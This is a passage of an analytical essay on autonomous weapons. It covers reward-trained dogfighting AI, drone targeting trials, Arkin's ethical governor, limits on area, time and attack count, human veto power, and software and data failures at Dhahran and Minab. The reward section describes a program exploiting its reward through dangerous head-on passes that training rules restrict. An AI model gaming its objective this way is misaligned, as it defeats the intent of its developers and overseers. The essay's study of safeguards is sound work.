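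If the learning takes place on the ground, a force can test a new version, freeze it and load it before the next flight. Scaleout's brochure *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) goes further, offering "continuous, autonomous learning that adapts to each node's environment". In a June 2026 demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, a laboratory computer in Uppsala kept learning after the team had cut its connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. That computer was on the ground and carried no weapon. A weapon that did the same would face Lundgren and Wood's objection that nobody could properly test it before use. The brochure also promises a record of every model version, which would help investigators establish which version flew, but they would still have to work out what that version responded to.

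### When the requirement is a reward

Labelled pictures are of little use for teaching a program to dogfight, because nobody can label the right stick movement at every instant. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries manoeuvres in a simulator, receives points for the results, and gradually adopts whatever scores the highest total. These points serve as the requirement, and the program may satisfy it in ways its developers would not have approved.

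In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights. It often won by flying straight at him and firing as they closed, an attack that Air Force training rules restrict because of the danger of collision. The goal was to shoot down one opponent, and nobody could die in a simulated collision. The program also received the other aircraft's exact position, which a real pilot would not have.

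A penalty for dangerous flying may be too small to prevent it, even when the developer thinks it amounts to a ban. Suppose a program earns 100 points for winning a fight and loses 100 for being shot down. Without head-on passes, it wins 60 percent of its fights and averages 20 points. With them, it wins 75 percent and averages 50, but in 5 percent of fights it comes closer to its opponent than the safety rules allow. A 500-point penalty for coming too close lowers that average by only 25 points, to 25, so the program still scores higher with head-on passes. The penalty would have to exceed 600 points for the program to score higher without them.

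If breaking a rule only reduces a program's reward, the program can still break it when doing so earns more reward than it loses. A rule that must always hold is better enforced outside the reward, for instance by separate software that blocks any manoeuvre that would break it. That software needs a written condition for when to act, and its sensors may not be able to measure that condition.

Programs trained in the same simulator can also fight quite differently if their rewards differ. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the method of the Lockheed Martin team that came second in the trials. The team used different rewards to train several programs, including an aggressive shooter and a more conservative one, and used another program to choose between them during the fight.

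DARPA and the Air Force later moved such programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16, which flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, and it fired no live weapons. Over 21 flights, the developers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. They were able to revise it quickly, but this was a lot of revision for behaviour that had already worked in simulation.

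By 2026 the US Air Force was flying uncrewed jets meant to accompany its fighters. Hindustan Times reports that one of them, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. In October an F-22 pilot gave tactical directions to an uncrewed jet, and its software carried them out. The Air Force calls its first aircraft of this kind semi-autonomous. Public accounts do not show how much of the jets' behaviour was learned from rewards. The dogfighting programs of 2020 and 2023 learned how to manoeuvre against an opponent that people had already chosen.

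### What two trials specified in advance

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, tested guidance modules from seven companies. The drones were multirotors larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) adds that the drone had to acquire the target independently. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

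Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a human still decides whether to strike. In service, the modules may therefore guide a drone to a vehicle that a person has picked, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

Sweden's trial came first, in January 2026, and left more decisions to the software. A drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running Scaleout's software, searched for targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A person started the mission by pressing a button, and a standby pilot could take over, but the drone needed no communications. Amir (2026) stresses in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

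| | Ukraine, September 2026 | Sweden, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people fixed beforehand | The type of vehicle, the flight distance and the minimum detection range | The map, the mission settings and the value of each kind of target |
| What the software did | Detected one moving vehicle and steered into it | Searched, located and ranked targets, then attacked the first |
| Result | Six of seven companies hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts | One strike, with about 200 seconds of searching in a mission of under 320 seconds |

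The Ukrainian criteria are clear, and a common test makes products much easier to compare. But the criteria reward hitting the vehicle, and the published version doesn't mention civilian traffic, decoys or bad weather. On a range where nothing else moves, a program that attacked any moving object could pass. This may be acceptable if a pilot picks every target and the module only has to keep tracking it. If an army later let the same module search for targets itself, the test would have measured how well it hits them, but would have provided almost no evidence of whether it avoids attacking anything else.

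In the Swedish trial, people had to say in advance which targets were worth more, which is useful for a commander to write down. But some target always ranks first, even when every target on the list is poor. If the engineering vehicle had driven away and the model had mistaken a snowplough for a less valuable military vehicle, the snowplough could have moved to the top. The drone would have needed a minimum score, or a person watching, to leave it alone.

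## Situations the designers did not foresee, and the limits meant to contain them

Once somebody has thought of the snowplough, engineers can add snowploughs to the tests. Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that such repairs never come to an end. Their argument has four premises:

- Combat produces situations that no list covers.
- Which facts matter depends on the situation, so nobody can tell the weapon beforehand what to look for.
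- The law sets standards, such as "excessive" harm, that call for judgement.
- The enemy looks for situations that the criteria handle badly, and creates them on purpose.

If all of this is true, a weapon using criteria fixed before launch will sooner or later attack something that the people who set them would have spared. This doesn't establish how often that would happen, or whether soldiers in the same place would do better.

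### Cases that no list covers

Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, gives a hypothetical example. A lieutenant in Sana'a has lost several men to snipers. He orders an autonomous weapon to go with a squad and strike any sniper's nest it detects, an order he has given before without trouble. In earlier fighting in the Caucasus, snipers had often used houses with certain features. The weapon finds a house with similar features, fires a rocket-propelled grenade at it and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have doubted that a sniper was there, because sun glare off a nearby glass building makes it hard to see on that side when patrols pass.

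Engineers could program the weapon to account for glare if they thought of it, but they would also have to think of everything else soldiers learn about a street, such as which families still live there and which staircases have collapsed. Even thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion combinations (2³⁰), so nobody can decide in advance what the weapon should do in each.

But nobody has to foresee every situation, because one rule can cover cases its author never imagined. "Never fire at a building" covers all billion. A weapon designed to attack tanks will probably not fire at a travelling circus, even though its engineers never considered circuses, because little in a circus resembles a tank. An unforeseen situation becomes dangerous when something in it matches the target profile, as Scherer's house did. An instruction to hold fire in unusual situations would not have saved the people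 inside, because the house matched a typical sniper's nest on everything the weapon measured.

The premise is therefore true in the narrower sense that some things nobody thought of will match the profile. In 2003, for example, an RAF Tornado descending towards a friendly airfield fitted a Patriot system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, although the crew made the decision to fire.

### The frame problem

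A soldier can remember the glare without first considering the colour of the houses or the price of bread. In philosophy, the frame problem is how to get a machine to find the relevant facts without examining all the irrelevant ones. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, explains it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and blows up the robot. Engineers build a second robot that works out the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb goes off while this robot is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still working through the irrelevant ones when the bomb goes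 off.

Klincewicz thinks weapons face the same difficulty. A weapon will sit idle if its software works through every possible consequence of an attack, but it will act rashly and harm civilians if the software skips that work. He says soldiers at least know when to stop thinking about the consequences.

Failing to act in time is a much less serious fault in some weapons than in others. A munition that runs out of fuel while still calculating has missed a target, but a ship may be lost if its gun is still calculating during an attack.

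Klincewicz accepts that the frame problem looks solvable. Programs that work by statistical association may avoid it, as may hybrids that filter information before reasoning about it. Such programs were mostly still a prospect in 2015, but large models trained on text and pictures can now predict that the bomb will move with the wagon without deducing irrelevant facts about the walls. His main objection to autonomous weapons, which better models do not remove, is that software good enough to solve the frame problem would be enormously complex and so have more bugs for hackers to exploit.

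The remaining part of the frame problem is more practical. A detector small enough for a drone like Scaleout's will contain little information about snipers and sunlight. Even a very large model could not use the glare unless somebody had supplied the position of the glass building and the times of the patrols.

### Surrender, wounds and excessive harm

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that recognising surrender requires recognising an intention, because the signs differ between conflicts and between units. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that surrender legally depends on outward acts. A soldier surrenders by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, or by coming out of shelter with his hands up and a white flag. An aircrew surrenders by waggling the aircraft's wings, and a ship by ceasing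 fire and lowering its flag. A soldier who wants to give up but keeps fighting remains a lawful target. For Heller, recognising surrender is object recognition, much like recognising a uniform.

This is a good answer to the claim that machines would need to understand emotions, but the law is more open-ended than Heller's list. The ICRC commentary he relies on introduces raised hands with "in general" and then adds "another way", which suggests that these are examples. The treaty rule also protects anyone an attacker should recognise "in the circumstances" as out of the fight. If a man drops his rifle and raises one arm because the other is broken, a programmer must already have decided whether one raised arm counts as surrender.

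A wounded fighter may make no signal. It is lawful to attack a sleeping soldier, as Heller notes, but not one whose wounds have left him unconscious. From a drone, both may look like a man in uniform lying still. Blood, a twisted leg or a shell that landed there a minute ago would suggest a wound, though none is conclusive. A rule against attacking anyone who lies still would protect the wounded man, but it would also protect snipers in firing positions.

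Proportionality is harder still. Heller concedes that machines will struggle to judge military advantage, and that there is often no common unit for comparing it with civilian harm. An attacker may have to weigh vital civilian infrastructure against one tank with four soldiers in it. He adds that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can apply the test either. That may well be true, but if competent people disagree about which attacks are excessive, developers have no agreed answers for training or testing a program.

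### An enemy who looks for the gaps

People fall for tricks too. Fighters have long disguised themselves as civilians and faked surrender, despite the considerable risk, and Heller reasons that they would have stopped if soldiers could recognize the deception. He also points out that a machine has no life to protect, so it can wait to see whether a man with a white flag reaches for his gun.

An enemy who finds a trick that fools an autonomous weapon can use it repeatedly. Soldiers who have been fooled can warn other units the same day, but a weapon's fixed target profile stays the same until somebody notices the trick and issues an update. Until then, the trick works on every copy of the weapon. The enemy has to find a gap in the profile first, but wreckage can help. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian investigators read a list of target types from an unencrypted Russian module.

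### Soldiers in the same situation

Heller argues more broadly that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and never panics. For example, Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The group argued that a person would understand the scene, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

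Heller varies the details of the case, in which a soldier encounters a mother and boys playing with toy guns. If the guns are recognisably toys, he argues, a machine could be the better judge, and it could be better still if the mother shouts "put your toys down" in a foreign language. If the guns look real and she says nothing clear, he grants that a person would understand the fear and the game better. He then makes the boys fifteen and the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die, and concludes that this soldier is quite likely to shoot.

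In *We Shot the Wrong People* (October 2026), former combat leader Ray Ramos draws the opposite lesson from his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were hit, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

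Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have prevented this, but he still opposes handing the decision to AI in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to tell which. He thinks AI computes rather than judges, and that more data will not change this.

The case gives Heller a strong example of human error under good conditions. But a machine with only those three reports would probably have fired too, because the reports agreed. It would have needed another source to contradict them, such as a tracker that showed where the other Rangers were.

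Ramos's reasons do not fully support his claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace a person here. A computer does compare pixels with learned patterns, but that does not show how often it would be wrong about the child. Heller's evidence that machine vision is already good enough is also thin, because neither figure he cites comes from conditions like a smoky street full of people who are hiding. One is the 94.78 percent accuracy of a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, and the other is the nearly 95 percent certainty with which a security product recognises some types of gun.

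Ramos currently has the better case on street fighting, because shopping photographs are not enough evidence that a weapon can do this. Settling the question would require trials that test soldiers and weapons in the same staged streets, with the soldiers as tired as they would be in war, and count the errors made by both.

### Where less foresight is enough

Ramos and Heller agree that autonomous weapons may work in easier surroundings. Ramos lists high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace, and Heller lists missile defence and attacks on submerged submarines. Blaze Media's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) proposes letting autonomous weapons attack warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, but requiring a person to authorise every attack in downtown Tehran.

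Engineers call the conditions for which they designed and tested a system its operating envelope. Designers need less foresight when the envelope is narrow, because fewer kinds of object can turn up and match the weapon's target profile. Under the sea, the main assumption is that no friendly or neutral submarine is in the area, and a navy can at least check where its own submarines are.

Even the open sky and sea are not simple settings for these weapons. The Patriot misidentifications of 2003 happened in airspace that the coalition controlled, with crews in charge. The Taiwan Strait is normally a busy shipping lane, so somebody would have to reduce civilian traffic and keep it low for the assumption of "minimal" traffic to hold. Crews can also surrender at sea, but a missile that recognises a warship by its shape on radar will not detect that the crew has lowered the flag.

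Lewis (2018) offers another reply in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the research centre CNA. He argues that common fears ignore the larger process for delivering force in which armed forces use weapons. Planners choose the place, intelligence staff study it, and commanders set conditions. Lewis considers the danger behind the usual fears low and thinks these fears can distract from more ordinary risks. He compares this to the oil company BP, whose staff had to put lids on their coffee cups while the hazards behind the Deepwater Horizon disaster went unaddressed.

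Lewis is right that a recognition error does not always become an attack. Whether the targeting process catches an unforeseen case depends on when someone learns the fact that reveals the problem. The squad in Sana'a knew about the glare and was standing near the weapon, so a few seconds' warning might have been enough. When a munition is loitering for two hours far behind the front, most of the process is already over. Lewis also warns that AI can make targeting decisions more opaque, and a planner who cannot see why the software chose a house has little basis for objecting.

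### Arkin's ethical governor

If nobody can foresee every situation, engineers might at least build in a last check before the weapon fires. The best-known design is the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Klincewicz calls it the strongest case for autonomous weapons, because a machine with such a check would not break the rules out of anger, exhaustion or revenge. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype with US Army funding and demonstrated it in simulation. It works like this:

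1. The weapon's ordinary control software proposes an attack. The governor sits between that software and the weapon release, so every lethal command has to pass through it.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". A target counts as identified only if the certainty score reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
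3. The governor checks every active prohibition. If a single one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one it blocks the attack, even if nothing forbids it.
5. It goes through the available weapons and release positions, discards those that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the damage from the rest. It then compares the least harmful option with the most that the target's importance allows.
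6. If an option passes, the weapon fires. Otherwise the governor withholds fire and reports why.

In symbols, the weapon fires only if

I and not (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and H ≤ L

Here, I means that the target is sufficiently identified, the Ps are prohibitions, the Os are obligations, H is the lowest estimated collateral harm, and L is the limit on that harm given the target's importance. In the prototype's hypothetical table, a target of importance 1 justifies no collateral damage, 2 justifies low damage, 3 and 4 medium damage, and 5 even high damage.

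In the first test, the simulated aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second test, a convoy of low importance stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but still put the people in the taxi at risk.

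The design's strengths are that doing nothing is the default, prohibitions override orders, and changing the prohibitions that come from the law of war takes special two-key permission. Because the governor checks a finite list of rules and a finite set of weapons and positions, it would not freeze while working through endless consequences, as Klincewicz worries a governor would. Its weakness is that it can act rashly, because it ignores any consequence that is not on the list. The prohibition that saved the mourners applied because they were in a cemetery, so the same funeral in an open field would not have triggered it.

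Everything also depends on what goes in.

| Input | How it can be wrong | What the governor then does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the target, with a certainty score | A lorry scores as a missile launcher | Treats the lorry as an identified target |
| Map of hospitals, landmarks and permitted zones | A clinic opened last week | Finds no prohibition |
| Number of civilians nearby | People are indoors, out of sight | Underestimates the harm |
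| Radius of the weapon's effects | The real radius is half as large again | Misses more than half of the danger area |
| Importance of the target | An officer rates it too high | Accepts more civilian harm |
| The rules themselves | Nobody wrote one for the case | Lets the attack through if an obligation applies |

The radius matters so much because the danger area grows with its square. If the true radius is 1.5 times the assumed one, the area is 2.25 times as large, and so is the expected number of casualties if people are evenly spread.

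Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of their work. Scherer's example of the house shows how much the governor's decisions depend on it. The governor would allow the grenade because the recognition software classifies the house as a sniper's nest with high certainty, the house is not a hospital, the order to strike nests creates the obligation to fire, and the sensors detect no civilians.

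One fix is to block an attack unless a recent survey has confirmed that there is no hospital, rather than only when the map shows one. A clinic missing from the map would then stop the attack, but so would any gap in the survey. If the rule often blocked attacks, the force using the weapons would be tempted to relax it.

It is unclear whether anyone will adopt the design. When the technology journalist Paul Hyman asked about the Pentagon's plans, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

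### Rules of engagement as executable clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) takes up the same idea with more attention to who gave which authority. It proposes that officers write the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan in pairs of ordinary-language paragraphs and clauses that a computer can evaluate. Before each governed act, a separate component tests the act against the clauses and can allow it, deny it or escalate it to a named person. For chosen kinds of attack, a commander and a legal officer may both have to agree.

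The most useful feature for unforeseen cases is that the weapon has no permission to do anything outside set limits. Before launch it receives clauses that fix the area, the period and the classes of target, and a dedicated chip enforces them even without a radio link. Arkin's governor also checks the permitted zone, but only as one prohibition among many.

| | Arkin's governor | Clauses proposed by Blycha and colleagues |
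|---|---|---|
| If the rules do not settle a case | Withholds fire, unless an obligation applies | Can refer the case to a person, if the clauses say so and a link exists |
| Collateral harm | Calculates it and compares it with a table | Leaves distinction and proportionality to the commander and legal officer |
| Record | Reports why it blocked an attack | Logs each verdict against the officer who approved the plan |
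| Evidence so far | Simulated demonstrations | A fictional search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain; results from simulations are still to come |

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a clause can omit something that turns out to matter, and the system does not constrain what the clauses omit. They suggest that software could learn from the cases people decide, provided it may narrow the machine's authority but never widen it. That is a sensible safeguard, but it cannot help with a case the system never escalated. If the clauses allow an attack on a sniper's nest and the software reports one, the system does not escalate the case, and people learn about the house only later. The proposal's application to lethal weapons is left to a separate paper.

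Armed forces already use much cruder rules of this kind. According to a Blaze Media column, a unit under "weapons hold" may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at anything it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The column argues that these three settings would also suit autonomous weapons.

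The weapons control settings differ greatly in how they treat objects nobody foresaw, though they may differ little for foreseen targets. "Free" permits an attack on every unknown object, including a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. "Tight" permits one only if the unknown object happens to match a hostile profile, which for a machine means that a score crossed a threshold. "Hold" usually leaves the decision to a person.

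### Limits on target, area, time and number

The simplest limits have an advantage over all these rules: they can reduce harm from a case without anyone having imagined it. Suppose that unforeseen objects which match the profile turn up at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour. Over an area A and a time T, a weapon will meet on average

r × A × T

of them. Nobody knows r. But halving both the area and the time cuts the average to a quarter, whatever r may be. If r were 0.002, a search of 100 square kilometres for two hours would meet 0.4 such objects on average, with a 33 percent chance of at least one. Half the area for half the time brings that chance down to about 10 percent.

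The ICRC wants autonomous weapons confined to certain classes of target, such as radars or warships. This prevents a weapon from mistaking a soldier with one raised arm or an unconscious man for a target, though it may still kill them if they are near the radar. The limit also fails when an object belongs to the right class but its status has changed, such as a radar that friendly troops have captured or a warship that has surrendered.

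A limit on the area where a weapon may search protects people outside it, including those in situations that no planner considered. It does not protect an ambulance that drives in, and halving the area achieves little if the remaining half contains a town. The limit also depends on the weapon's navigation, so an enemy who feeds it false satellite-navigation signals can shift the boundary. Limiting where a weapon may search also does not guarantee where it will land, as the case of the people sheltering near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows.

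A limit on how long the weapon can operate keeps it from acting on outdated information about an area. If allied troops take over an enemy radar an hour after launch, a weapon with a 30-minute limit will already have stopped, but one with a two-hour limit could still attack them. A time limit does not help if the planners were wrong from the start, and an enemy radar crew that knows the limit can switch off the radar and wait.

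Blaze Media reports that Directive 3000.09 already requires designs that keep each engagement within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. As of November, Blycha and colleagues had found no public sign of an update.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. If a drone carries eight small bombs and its model mistakes school buses for troop carriers, a cap of one won't prevent the first attack on a bus, but it will prevent a second. A munition that destroys itself on impact has a built-in cap of one, but fifty of them can still make fifty attacks, and a cap for the whole group works only if they can exchange data on what they have hit. A cap of eight shots would be absurd for a ship under attack by twelve missiles.

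A self-destruct mechanism is meant to keep a weapon that has found no target from lying armed in a field where a child or a farmer could find it. It can also stop a lost weapon from drifting into places nobody planned for. It does nothing to prevent mistaken attacks before it triggers, and it may fail. If it works 98 percent of the time, about 20 of every thousand unused munitions will be left behind. Designers also have to choose where the weapon destroys itself, because a warhead that explodes on schedule could still do so over a village.

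### The power to stop

Of these limits, only a person who can call off an attack can respond to a fact nobody wrote down. Someone who sees the funeral or remembers the glare can stop the attack. This works only if the person has the understanding, time and working link that the ICRC lists as conditions for intervening. In 2003, people could still have aborted the Patriot missile that killed the F/A-18 pilot, but they believed the track was real.

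When the operator is dead, asleep or cut off by jamming, a weapon that needs approval to attack holds fire, but one that the operator can only veto attacks. Under the clauses that Blycha and colleagues propose, an order revoking the mission takes effect only when it reaches the weapon, so a drone out of contact carries on until its preset limits end its authority.

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of targets grows, even when the communications link is good. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a target properly, so she can check 180 an hour. If the software proposes 300 an hour, she must either leave 120 unexamined or spend only 12 seconds on each. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that in Ukraine the volume of targets and the speed of fighting can make human approval meaningless, even if it continues in name. It reports that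 one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Such losses leave fewer people to examine targets and give commanders a strong reason to reduce the number of operators they need.

A force can protect the operator's time by having the weapon propose fewer targets, or by letting unreviewed proposals lapse. Either way, some real targets escape. A commander who is losing ground will find that hard to accept, and a single default setting in the software may determine whether an unreviewed proposal lapses or goes ahead.

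## How small errors in code or data cause large harm

The power to call off an attack doesn't help an operator when the weapon fails to track its target. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the missile killed 28 people and wounded 97, and that no Patriot battery fired at it. The Patriot battery protecting the air base had a crew in charge, but its computer failed to track the Scud. The failure began with an error of less than a ten-millionth of a second in one stored number.

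### The clock at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to how the computer handled time. Its clock kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1.

In binary, 0.1 has no end. It runs 0.000110011001100…, much as one third runs 0.333… in decimal. The registers that held numbers during a calculation had only 24 bits, so the computer cut off the rest. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was

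0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

which is too small by about one part in a million. The total error follows by multiplication:

- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.00000009537 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Error after 100 hours: 0.3433 seconds

When the Scud arrived, the battery had been running for just over 100 hours.

A timing error of a third of a second was enough to lose the missile because of how the Patriot tracked targets. Once the radar had found something that moved like a Scud, the software calculated a small region of sky, called the range gate, where a real Scud should appear next. It processed echoes from inside the gate and ignored everything else. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, so an error in the time shifted the gate.

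GAO gives the shift after 100 hours as 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere it gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), which would make the shift 575 metres.

| Hours running | Error in seconds | Shift at about 2,000 m/s (GAO's table) | Shift at 1,676 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 6 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m |
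| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 276 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 575 m |

The Dhahran battery would have lost the Scud at either speed. Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 percent after 8 hours, and since the error grows steadily, the shift would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for five times as long.

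### A repair that reached only part of the program

Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that the shortened number does not fully explain the failure. To follow a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If the times it records for both pulses are too short by one part in a million, so is the interval between them. For two pulses one second apart, the computer would get 0.999999 seconds, and its prediction for a Scud would be off by about 2 millimetres, however long the battery had been running.

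According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because programmers updated only part of the code. While adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they wrote a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time for one pulse from an accurate time for another. After 100 hours, an interval of one second came out as 1.3433 seconds.

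Skeel does not say who told him this, and GAO does not mention it. But his account explains why the errors did not cancel, which GAO's does not explain. If he is right, either conversion method would have worked had the programmers used it everywhere.

### How long the crews would run it

The Army originally wanted the Patriot for Europe, where batteries would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. The software therefore relied on a domain assumption that nobody would run it continuously for days. This assumption became false in Saudi Arabia and Israel, where the Army generally put batteries in permanent positions.

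The Patriot project office in Alabama received the Israeli measurements on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for eight hours or more. They still changed the software, and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. They presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

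GAO found that the officials had never used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an order to restart it every few hours would have prevented the shift without new code. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. Army officials blamed wartime transport for the delay, but *Machine Failing* argues that the upgrade had low priority.

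American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army learned of the problem only because the Israelis used recorders on theirs.

A correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them. But the clock error prevented the battery from trying to intercept the missile.

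### Kandahar, the date line and the training tape

In December 2001 an American air controller north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, was using a GPS receiver to get the coordinates of a Taliban position when he changed the receiver's battery. It restarted showing its own location, and he passed those coordinates to a bomber. The 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. A senior defence official gave reporters this explanation in March 2002. People chose the target and ordered the strike, and the bomb went where they had sent it. A blank screen after the restart would have been safer than valid coordinates for the wrong place, because the controller would have had to enter the target again.

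*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) relays an account that a retired Air Force general gave on CNN in 2007. Eight F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific on their first deployment there when they reached the international date line, and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone involved knew that the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Flying in a group did not protect the pilots from the fault, because every aircraft had the same software and crossed the same line.

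In 1979, American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. *Machine Failing* attributes the alert to a coincidence in which somebody inserted data from a training tape while a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The United States began preparing to retaliate, but people still controlled the weapons and did not launch them. A training tape is meant to resemble an attack as closely as possible, so checking whether the data looked realistic would not have exposed the error. The computers needed a reliable marker to distinguish exercises from live warnings.

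### The school at Minab

A wrong entry in a database can do as much harm as a wrong line of code. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. People approved the target and officers set the coordinates for the Tomahawk cruise missiles, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. Researchers have identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

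By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its investigation, and President Trump had said he did not think the United States was responsible. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from satellite pictures and officials who spoke anonymously.

There is strong evidence that the data on the school was out of date. The building had once been part of the naval base next to it, but satellite pictures showed that between 2013 and 2016 Iranians had fenced it off from the base, opened public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. In March The New York Times (2026) reported the investigators' preliminary finding that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose coding still labelled the building as a military target.

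An official told the Associated Press that at least one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the analyst had recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

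The military had procedures that should have caught the error. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that each entry in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it current, and that lawyers and commanders review targets before a strike. One person familiar with the process thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff. The Pentagon had also cut back an office that was updating its lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. A former branch chief in that office told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

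The same kind of mistake led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. According to The New York Times, the CIA had relied on old maps and thought the embassy was a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked.

The role of AI is less certain. American planners used Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence from many sources. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. No published evidence shows that Maven put the school on the target list, and a former senior defence official told the newspaper that the site was probably already on a list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had missed the school or failed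 to update the database.

Later reporting gives AI a larger role in the attack. Investigators found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery all contributed, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

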